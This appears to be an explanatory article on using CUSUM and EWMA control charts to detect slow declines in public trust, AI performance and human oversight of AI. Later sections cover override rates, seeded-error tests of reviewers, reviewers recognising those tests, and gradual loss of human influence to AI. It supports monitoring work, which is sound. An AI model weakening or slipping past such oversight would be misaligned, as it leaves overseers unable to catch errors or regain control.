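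Survey firms rarely get a simple random sample. Some groups are harder to reach, so the firm gives their answers extra weight, and unequal weights make the result less precise. The design effect is the factor by which the weighting raises the variance. With a design effect of 1.5, 1,000 interviews are about as precise as 667 from a simple random sample, and the sampling error is 1.9 points. A design effect of 1.5 is realistic, since it implies a margin of error of ±3.8 points for 1,001 adults, and Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), the latest results of a yearly US poll on confidence in institutions, gives ±4 for a sample of that size. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports ±4.1 points for 1,036 adults, which implies a design effect of about 1.8.

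If real opinion also varies by 2 points from year to year, sigma is √(1.9² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, because variances add. A fall of half a point a year is then only 0.18 sigma.

Ignoring noise, a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 stays at zero for two years, then adds 0.04, 0.23, 0.41 and so on in successive years. It passes a limit of *h* = 5 in year 10, when trust has fallen five points. With *h* = 1.44 it signals in year 7, after a fall of 3.5 points, but raises a false alarm about every 20 years. The government's 30% trigger is slower than either. There is an even chance that at least one reading will have fallen below 30% by about year 15, when the true level is 32.5%.

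### Larger samples and more frequent surveys

The table shows when a CUSUM with *h* = 5 would signal the same decline under different survey designs, again ignoring noise.

| Survey | Sigma (points) | Years to signal | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people every two years | 2.8 | 14 | 7 |
| 1,000 people a year | 2.8 | 10 | 5 |
| 4,000 people a year | 2.2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| The whole population every year | 2.0 | 8 | 4 |
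| 1,000 people every quarter | 2.8 | 6.5 | 3.3 |

Quadrupling the sample saves only one year, because it does nothing about the real swings in opinion. Even asking everybody would save only two.

The advantage of quarterly surveys in the last row depends on each quarter's swing being independent of the one before. That might hold for reactions to one week's headlines. But if a recession depresses trust for a whole year, all four surveys reflect the same drop, and together they provide little more information than one survey of 4,000 people.

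Neither remedy deals with people who refuse to answer. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) points out that pollsters' published margins cover only sampling error. A constant bias has little effect on a control chart because it shifts the baseline and the new readings equally, but a growing bias can hide a decline. Trust surveys are especially prone to a growing bias because people who distrust institutions may also distrust pollsters. If trust fell from 40% to 35% while people without trust became a fifth less likely to respond than the rest, the survey would still show 40%.

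### Confidence in the police

Gallup's poll is about the closest real match to the invented survey. Gallup telephones about 1,000 Americans, usually each June, and asks how much confidence they have in a list of institutions. Most of the series have no stable period to use as a baseline. Confidence in organised religion fell from 59% in 1998 to 33% in 2026, with few long pauses. Confidence in banks fell from 53% in 2004 to 21% in 2012, rose to 38% in 2020, and fell again to 28% in 2026.

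Confidence in the police comes closest to a flat baseline, averaging 58.2% from 1998 to 2012 with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If the sampling error was about 1.9 points throughout, real opinion varied by about 2.1 points, so the figures in the invented case are reasonable.

A CUSUM with that baseline, *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 would have run as follows:

| Year | Confidence in police | CUSUM for a fall |
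|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 57% | 0 |
| 2014 | 53% | 1.3 |
| 2015 | 52% | 3.0 |
| 2016 | 56% | 3.3 |
| 2017 | 57% | 3.2 |
| 2018 | 54% | 4.1 |
| 2019 | 53% | **5.5** |
| 2020 | 48% | 8.5 |
| 2021 | 51% | 10.5 |
| 2022 | 45% | 14.7 |

The chart signals in 2019, as does an EWMA with λ = 0.2 and the usual limits. A Shewhart chart signals in 2020, when confidence first drops below 49.6%. Confidence averaged 47% from 2020 to 2026, so the decline was real and lasting.

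This result is encouraging, but it overstates how well the CUSUM performs. The police series was the steadiest of the 17 in the poll, and choosing it and its baseline years required hindsight. Neighbouring readings in the baseline also have a correlation of about 0.5. With the limit of 13 given earlier for that much autocorrelation, the CUSUM would have signalled in 2022, two years after the Shewhart chart with its ordinary limits.

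Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* describes the decline in average confidence since 1979 as a series of steep drops with partial recoveries, rather than a gradual slide. If trust usually falls this way, the CUSUM has less of an advantage over a simpler chart. One exception is confidence in large technology companies, which has fallen from 32% to 20% since Gallup first asked about it in 2020, but a chart of it would have no baseline from before the decline.

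### Trust in the US government

A longer series has the opposite problem, because its stable period came after most of the fall. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) collects polls that asked Americans how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The share answering "just about always" or "most of the time" was 73% in 1958, 36% in 1974 and 17% in September 2025. In Pew Research Center's own polls since 2013, the share has averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A chart that used those years as its baseline would treat about 20% as normal.

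The readings are also irregular. The collection has ten polls from 2010 and none from 2016 or 2018, and the polls come from six sources. In October 2011 a Pew poll found 20% trust, and a CBS/*New York Times* poll found 10% about two weeks later. Some of that gap may reflect a real change in trust, but an analyst who mixed pollsters would have to estimate how far each one usually differs from the others. Using one pollster avoids this but leaves fewer readings.

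Trust also depends heavily on who is president. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans, while overall trust fell only from 22% to 17%. Such opposite shifts can cancel out completely in an average. Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low* found that average confidence in nine institutions was the same in 2025 as the year before, although it fell five points among Democrats and rose nine among Republicans.

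An analyst could treat changes in the president's party like seasonal variation and chart supporters of that party separately from everyone else. The long decline would still be visible. In Pew's polls, 53% of Republicans trusted the government in February 2006 and 26% in September 2025, both times under a Republican president.

### When the survey itself changes

Pew moved its trust question from telephone interviews to an online panel in 2020, and ran both for a while to see whether the answers differed. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views of Government* reports 20% trust by either method, which is good evidence that the switch didn't break the trust series. The check was necessary because the method can change the answers. In the same comparison, 52% of people preferred a bigger government when asked online, but only 45% did by telephone. In the invented survey, an unadjusted jump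 of seven points would be two and a half sigma, enough to trigger a false alarm within a few years or hide more than a decade of decline.

Changing the question can have a larger effect. In spring 2026 the Partnership for Public Service, a US non-profit, asked Americans the trust question from the OECD's international survey. Its report, *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*, found that 27% said they trusted the federal government, ten percentage points more than in Pew's poll a few months earlier. The surveys also differ in timing and method, so the wording may not account for the whole gap.

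The OECD's survey is too new for a control chart. It has had three waves, in 2021, 2023 and 2025, so a baseline of 20 readings would take about 40 years. OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that an average of 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government. ot.gr (2026), a Greek news site, reports that the average was 39% two years earlier, while trust in Greece fell from 32% to 24%.

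Comparing two waves directly can still be useful. Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* reports a sample of 2,004 people in New Zealand. If Greece's sample was similar, and real opinion there varies by 2 points as in the invented case, the difference between two waves has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. A fall of eight points would then be unusual in a given country, but ordinary variation would produce at least one fall that large among 30 countries about one time in five. The Greek fall is worth explaining, though it may not be the start of a trend.

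### Charts of opinion data

There seems to be no published CUSUM or EWMA chart of long-term trust in institutions. The nearest examples track party support. Forecast UK's *EWMA Analysis of YouGov Poll Shares* (2015) applied an EWMA with λ = 0.2 to polls that YouGov ran about five times a week before the British general election. It set the limits at two standard deviations, required two breaches in a row for a signal, and calculated a new baseline from five polls after each signal. By late March it had identified three significant movements in Conservative support since the start of the year.

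Some of those movements were probably chance. Even if the baseline were known exactly, an EWMA would cross limits that narrow by chance about once every two months of such polling. Requiring two breaches makes signals somewhat rarer. The five-poll baseline is a bigger weakness, because its standard error is 0.45 sigma and the limits are only 0.67 sigma from it.

The polls were also biased, and a control chart can't detect a bias that was there from the start. Rivers and Wells report in *Polling Error in the 2015 UK General Election* that YouGov's final poll had the two main parties tied at 34%, but the Conservatives won by 37.7% to 31.2%.

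Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025) report a more rigorous study, with a good baseline and plentiful data, in *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*. They used 625 German polls from 2020 to 2023, with the first 62 as a baseline, and applied four existing tests to support for the Christian Democrats and the Greens. Most of the tests came from a family also known as CUSUM. Every test signalled within 35 polls, or about two months, and then stopped. Bastian and colleagues don't regard these signals as mistakes, since party support is never constant, but an analyst who relied on the tests would have missed the much larger movements that came later.

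Their own method tests whether support has moved by more than a chosen amount, which is the same idea as the indifference region described earlier. The method keeps running after a signal, and for the Christian Democrats, the deviation it could establish grew from under one point to about six by early 2022.

Other work is less closely related. *Real Time Sentiment Change Detection of Twitter Data Streams* (2018) used a pair of CUSUMs to detect changes in the mood of tweets, and *Changing presidential approval* (2022) estimated after the fact when opinion of US presidents had shifted.

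### When is a fall in trust bad news?

Unlike a lower adenoma detection rate, lower trust is not always worse, because people can trust an institution too much. Confidence in organised religion fell from 60% in 2001 to 45% in 2002, when the *Boston Globe* exposed how Catholic leaders had protected abusive priests. Gallup names clergy abuse among the causes of declining confidence. A chart would have signalled this fall quickly. But the abuse took place while trust was high, and the public was right to lower its opinion after learning of it. An official who responded to the signal by trying to restore trust, without changing how the church handled abuse, would have made things worse.

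Charting trust next to a measure of the institution's performance helps explain a decline. The OECD describes its trust survey as a complement to performance indicators. If complaints, delays or proven misconduct have risen, a fall in trust is probably deserved. If performance has held steady, the cause may be misinformation, partisanship, or some failing that the performance measure doesn't cover.

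A rise in trust in AI could be a bad sign. AP-NORC found that only 20% of Americans think it is easy to check whether AI-generated information is accurate. If trust in such information rose while that figure stayed the same, many people would be relying on answers they couldn't verify. A more useful indicator would be how often people accept an AI's wrong answers compared with its right ones, though measuring that requires a test rather than an opinion poll.

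### Can a national series show that AI is the cause?

Even a clear signal would not show that AI had reduced trust. A national survey gives one figure per wave, and AI has spread at the same time as inflation, wars and changes of government. Gallup's explanation of the long US decline includes recessions, the Iraq War, Supreme Court decisions, the backlash against Covid policies and political polarisation, but not AI.

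The timing doesn't suggest AI as a cause either. Average confidence in Gallup's nine longest-running institutions was 27% in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, and 27% again in June 2026. AI could still have lowered confidence while something else raised it, and the series can't be used to separate the two effects.

Comparing places or groups that adopted AI at different times would be more informative than charting one national series. Suppose one survey samples 1,000 people in regions where public offices use AI heavily, and another samples 1,000 in regions where they don't. The difference between the two results has a sampling error of 2.7 points, about the same as the sigma of the national series, but national news affects both groups, so its effect on the difference largely cancels out.

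Larger samples then help much more than they did for the national figure. With 4,000 people in each group, sigma falls to 1.3 points if the shared swings cancel completely. If trust fell half a point a year faster in the regions with more AI, a CUSUM with *h* = 5 would signal in about year 7. Analysts would still have to rule out other differences between the regions, such as age, income and party, unless the government had introduced the systems in a random order.

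## Can the charts detect a loss of human control over AI?

People who worry about losing control of AI may mean that an AI system gets worse at its task, that its human reviewers stop catching its mistakes, or that people in general lose influence over companies, governments and culture. Each kind of loss needs its own indicator because they can occur separately. For example, a loan assessment system could become more accurate every year while the staff who check its decisions pay less attention. Some losses are much easier to chart than others, because an AI system may produce thousands of results a week, while a measure of people's influence may produce one a year.

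### The performance of the AI system

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews how medical AI declines as patients, equipment and treatments change, and warns that a gradual decline may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. It cites a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates, so a chart of ranking accuracy would probably have given no signal.

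*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to test a CUSUM on a system that looks for suspicious mammograms. The chart tracked the system's sensitivity, the share of suspicious cases it flags, which was 68% overall. The simulation drew 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms from existing records and, after batch 100, added many more images from a group for which the system performed poorly. When the extra images came from patients aged 80 or over, the chart signalled after two batches and gave four false alarms. When they came from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, it signalled after one batch and gave one false alarm.

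In the simulation, the share of patients aged 80 or over jumped from about 5% of each batch to about 35%, a change that would take decades in a real clinic. Each batch contained only about 34 suspicious cases, so chance alone would move its sensitivity by about 8 points. Delays this short may therefore be partly luck.

A working clinic would also have to find out which cases the AI had missed. In the simulation, the correct answers came from doctors' earlier ratings of the images, but if doctors now read mammograms with the AI's help, its mistakes can affect their ratings. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists became significantly less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

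Suppose the system's true sensitivity falls from 68% to 55%, and radiologists accept half of its misses as normal. Out of 100 suspicious cases, the AI flags 55, and the radiologists find about 22 of the other 45. The clinic then records 77 suspicious cases, of which the AI flagged 55, so the chart would show a slight improvement in sensitivity, to 71%.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to check it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) discusses an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would return without further care. Doctors give all 100 a follow-up appointment, which prevents 20 returns. The share of correct warnings then seems to fall from 60% to 40%, and a CUSUM would signal, although the algorithm is as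 good as before.

Looking only at patients who had no follow-up doesn't solve the problem, because doctors mostly skip follow-up for patients they consider safe. In this group, the algorithm's warnings look less accurate than they are, and its all-clears look more accurate.

One remedy is to assign some follow-ups at random and give extra weight to patients who received the less likely option. For example, a patient who had a one-in-five chance of getting no follow-up and got none counts as five. Another remedy is to check whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group of patients. Feng and colleagues compared CUSUMs with and without these adjustments in twelve simulated settings. The unadjusted chart was the fastest when risk rose for all patients, partly because follow-ups had already pushed its indicator down, but it was among the slowest in some other settings. Of the adjusted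 methods, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect a real decline. Random assignment helped in only some settings.

The weighting method relies on data from patients whom doctors treated against the algorithm's advice, and these patients become rarer as the algorithm becomes more accurate. If doctors always follow the advice, the records no longer show what would have happened otherwise. Doctors' deference, which weakens human review, therefore also makes the AI's performance harder to measure.

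### Why override rates mislead

The easiest indicator of human review is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which covers how to measure companies' use of AI, reports that researchers treat this rate and override accuracy as core indicators of whether people trust an AI system to the right degree. But a low override rate is hard to interpret. EDPS cites an external audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The override rate would be 5% if the algorithm was wrong 5% of the time and police caught every mistake, or if it was wrong 20% of the time and they caught a quarter of the mistakes.

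A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. In the table, reviewers override only real errors.

| | AI error rate | Share of errors caught | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| The AI improves | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Review gets worse | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |
| Both get worse | 20% | 40% | 8% | 12% |

A CUSUM that allows one false alarm per 10,000 decisions would detect the fall from 8% to 4% after about 300 decisions, but it couldn't show whether uncaught errors had halved or tripled. In the last row, uncaught errors increase sixfold, and the chart gives no signal because the override rate hasn't changed.

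Override accuracy doesn't help here, because every override in the table is correct. It shows whether reviewers reject good outputs but misses the bad ones they accept. Some companies can't calculate it at all. According to *Adoption Telemetry*, software often keeps no record linking a person's later correction to the AI output it replaced.

There are good reasons to expect review to get worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely, and they lose skill because they do less of the work themselves. Their position paper draws on users' own accounts and on research into other kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how fast these abilities decline.

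From a literature review and 14 expert interviews, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Signals in the Noise* that monitoring has to cover how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. In their account, as agents prove useful, operators check them less critically and gradually give them decisions that nobody meant to hand over.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means to do so. The override rate does not show how much harm oversight prevents, because a rate of 4% can occur with very different amounts of harm. An organisation needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss.

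### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that someone plants to test whether a reviewer catches it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies developing the most advanced AI plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, among the work of their AI agents and record the share that both automated monitors and human reviewers miss. Similarly, US medical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

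Suppose reviewers normally catch 90% of seeded errors and their manager wants to know quickly if that falls to 80%. The miss rate would double from 10% to 20%, as in the earlier inspector example, so the CUSUM uses the same weights. On average, the sum falls by 0.037 per test before the change and rises by 0.044 per test afterwards.

With 20 seeded errors a week, one false alarm in about 100 weeks means one per 2,000 tests. Siegmund's approximation, adapted to these weights, gives

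(e^*b* − *b* − 1)/0.037 = 2,000, so *b* ≈ 4.37

delay ≈ (*b* − 1 + e^(−*b*))/0.044 ≈ 77 tests

The chart therefore takes a little under four weeks on average to detect the fall. If the AI makes 100 real errors a week, about 40 more than usual get through in that time. A smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, would take about ten weeks to detect.

The delay depends on the number of tests. These figures are for the fall to 80%, with the same false alarm rate of one in 100 weeks:

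| Seeded errors a week | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 weeks |
| 20 | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 8 days |

The tests also resolve the ambiguity of the override rate. If reviewers catch a share *c* of seeded errors, and real errors are equally hard to find, then

errors that get through = override rate × (1 − *c*)/*c*

With an override rate of 4%, this gives 1% when *c* is 80% and 6% when *c* is 40%, as in the table.

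Where automated monitors check the work before people do, the point at which the company plants errors affects how quickly a chart detects a decline in human review. If monitors catch 90% of the planted errors and people catch 80% of the rest, 2% get past both. If the human catch rate halves to 40%, the combined miss rate rises to 6%. With 20 planted errors a week, a chart of the combined rate takes about five weeks to detect this change, because only two errors a week reach a person. If the company sent 20 a week directly to its reviewers, a chart of their catch rate would detect the change in about a week. The combined rate is closer to what the public cares about, so a company would want both charts.

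### Reviewers who recognise the tests

Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, which gives an override rate of 5%. If they catch 90% of the seeded errors, the formula would put the share of outputs with an uncaught error at about 0.6%, when it is really 5%.

With a constant difference of this kind, the chart could still detect a decline, though more slowly. The problem is worse if reviewers gradually learn to recognise the seeded errors. Suppose their catch rate for real errors falls from 90% to 80%, while the share of seeded errors that they recognise, and therefore always catch, grows from none to half. They then catch all of the recognised half and 80% of the rest, which averages 90%, so the chart shows no change.

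Reviewers are most likely to recognise seeded errors when real errors are rare. A reviewer who sees one real error a week and 20 seeded ones will soon learn that an error is almost certainly a test. Testing also changes the behaviour being measured. EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection, a security screening technique that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. This keeps screeners alert and helps them learn, so it may be worth doing even if nobody charts the results. But it measures how well people perform when they expect regular tests. If an office stopped the tests to save money, its reviewers would become less alert and it would have no test results to show the decline.

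Test designers can make tests harder for reviewers to recognize by copying real mistakes that were discovered later, using each one only once, and keeping test writers separate from reviewers. They can also compare results on old and new kinds of test. If reviewers catch 95% of the familiar kind and 70% of a new kind, the average is a poor guide to how many real errors they catch.

An organisation can also estimate a reviewer's catch rate from real errors. A second person reviews a random sample of real outputs without seeing the first person's decisions, a version of what EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. The estimate is the share of errors found by the second reviewer that the first also caught. This takes far more work than seeding errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the second reviewer finds 80% of the errors, they must review 250 outputs a week to get 20 comparisons. The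 estimate will also be too high if both reviewers miss the same difficult errors, which is likely when both defer to the AI. An organisation could do this a few times a year to check whether its seeded errors are realistic.

### People's influence over institutions

Even with good reviewers, people in general could lose their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling. The economy, the state and culture serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, voters, soldiers and audiences. If AI replaces people in these roles one reasonable step at a time, institutions have less need to respond to people.

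The paper calls for metrics to track this. For the economy, it suggests measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, as well as labour's share of income. For culture, it suggests the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates, and for politics, the complexity of legislation and AI's role in making policy. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard inspired by the same concern, gathers indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, along with recent news. To detect slow change, somebody would still have to give each indicator a baseline and decide what size of change matters.

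Labour's share of income is the part of national income that goes to workers. The US publishes it every quarter and has a long record of it. But the record has no obvious stable period, since income was shifting from labour to capital decades before modern AI. Neighbouring quarters are also closely correlated. If the correlation is 0.9, nineteen quarterly readings carry about as much information about the mean as one independent reading. A CUSUM that gave one false alarm a century would then take about 16 years to detect a one-sigma fall.

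Labour's share of income also measures influence only indirectly. It can fall because of trade, monopolies or rising rents. People could earn less from work but keep their influence, for instance if they owned the AI companies through pension funds and still controlled the government. Wages could also hold up for workers who merely approve whatever an AI decides.

The share of popular content that AI creates is closer to the concern, and an analyst could estimate it by sampling popular articles or videos every week. Its baseline is close to zero, so a rise can be seen without a sensitive chart. The problem is measuring it consistently. Suppose a detection program identifies 90% of AI-written articles and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI writes 30% of popular articles, the program flags 30.5% of all popular articles. If AI's share then rises to 45%, but newer models write so naturally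 that the program identifies only 60% of their articles, it flags 29.8%, slightly less than before, even though the true share has risen by half.

The analyst could correct for this by regularly testing the program on articles of known origin, much as an office tests reviewers with seeded errors. The analyst would still have to decide how to count an article that a person drafted and an AI rewrote, and changing that rule would make earlier and later figures impossible to compare. Even an accurate figure would not show whether AI had changed what people think or want.

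### When the change is obvious

Some changes are too large to need a control chart. Suppose an AI company publishes the share of its own research projects that its AI model leads, and this share rises from 1% in February to 26% in August. If each figure came from a random sample of 1,000 projects, the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points in February and 1.4 in August, so chance could not explain the 25-point rise.

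Despite the rise, people may have lost little control if they still set the AI's goals, check its results and can stop it. The share also doesn't show whether people do less than before. For example, the AI's share would be 26% if it now led 35 projects and the company's staff still led 100, as they did in February.

If the company used its own models to judge who led each project, it would have a conflict of interest, and a newer model that rated the same work differently could produce a false trend. To check the ratings, the company could have each new model rate the same set of past projects and ask outside researchers to rate a sample.

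The share would be more informative alongside a measure of how well supervisors review the AI's work. If they catch 90% of seeded errors, a 26% share may simply reflect a productive division of labour. If they catch 40%, more than a quarter of the company's research depends on checks that miss most errors.

A level threshold is more useful than a CUSUM for a share that rises this fast, provided the company decides beforehand what to do when the share reaches it. For example, the company could promise that its AI will not lead more than half of the work until outside testers confirm that supervisors still catch 90% of seeded errors. The company might not have long to prepare. If the share keeps growing by 25 points every six months, it will pass 50% by the following February. If the odds keep multiplying as fast as they did from February to August, it will be above 90% by then. Two readings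 are too few to show which forecast is better, or whether growth will soon slow. Either way, a board that reviewed the figure once a year could miss most of the transition.

### Is there enough time to respond?

A signal is useful only if somebody can still act on it. This gives a condition that applies to every indicator:

detection delay + response time < time until the loss is hard to reverse

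*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a similar measure for a single flaw. It adds up the time from an agent's action to an automated warning, from the warning to human review, and from the review to a fix. The same sum works for slower losses. Suppose a chart of seeded errors takes four weeks to signal that review has got worse, and the manager needs three months to confirm the problem, cut workloads and retrain staff. The total of about four months is fast enough if the company will still have people who understand the work for another two years. A fall in labour's share of income might take 16 years to detect and several more to reverse through taxes or laws. If the loss becomes hard to undo after 15 years, the chart is too slow even if the government responds at once.

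Response time can also grow while a decline goes unnoticed, as experienced staff leave, people lose the skill to work without AI, and managers stop maintaining the procedures they used before AI. A long detection delay therefore leaves less time to respond and makes the response slower.

An optimist would say the condition usually holds. If AI's effects unfold over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, most institutions can tolerate a delay of months or even a few years. Many losses of control are also partial and reversible, since a company can hire more reviewers or limit what an agent may do without approval. AI also tends to produce the most data where it is changing work fastest, so detection can speed up with the change. For example, a company that doubles its use of AI agents can also seed twice as many errors.

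A pessimist would reply that nobody knows how much time there is until it has run out. Bollinger and colleagues point out that some forms of governance depend on learning from experience after deployment, but a loss of control may be irreversible. In the scenario that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together, so a government that should repair the damage may have become less responsive to them. Competition is another obstacle, because a company that slows down after a signal may lose customers to one that doesn't. On this view, better charts don't help much, because detection delay isn't the main problem. A jump in AI-led research from 1% to 26% would be obvious without a chart, but the company would still have to decide what to do about it.

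The optimist has the better case for human review within one organisation, because detection takes only weeks, one manager can order a response, and the organisation can restore human checks if it has kept people who know how to do them. The pessimist's doubts are harder to answer for society as a whole, because the indicators are slow or unreliable, many institutions must agree on a response, and estimates of the time available are guesses.

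Organisations can improve their chances of regaining control by preparing before a chart signals. They can keep some staff in practice without AI, avoid contracts that make a system hard to replace, and decide who has the authority to switch it off. They can also measure part of the response time by turning the AI off and recording how long people take to resume the work. If that time grows from two hours to two days over several drills, control is getting harder to recover, even if the AI performs perfectly and the reviewers still catch every seeded error.
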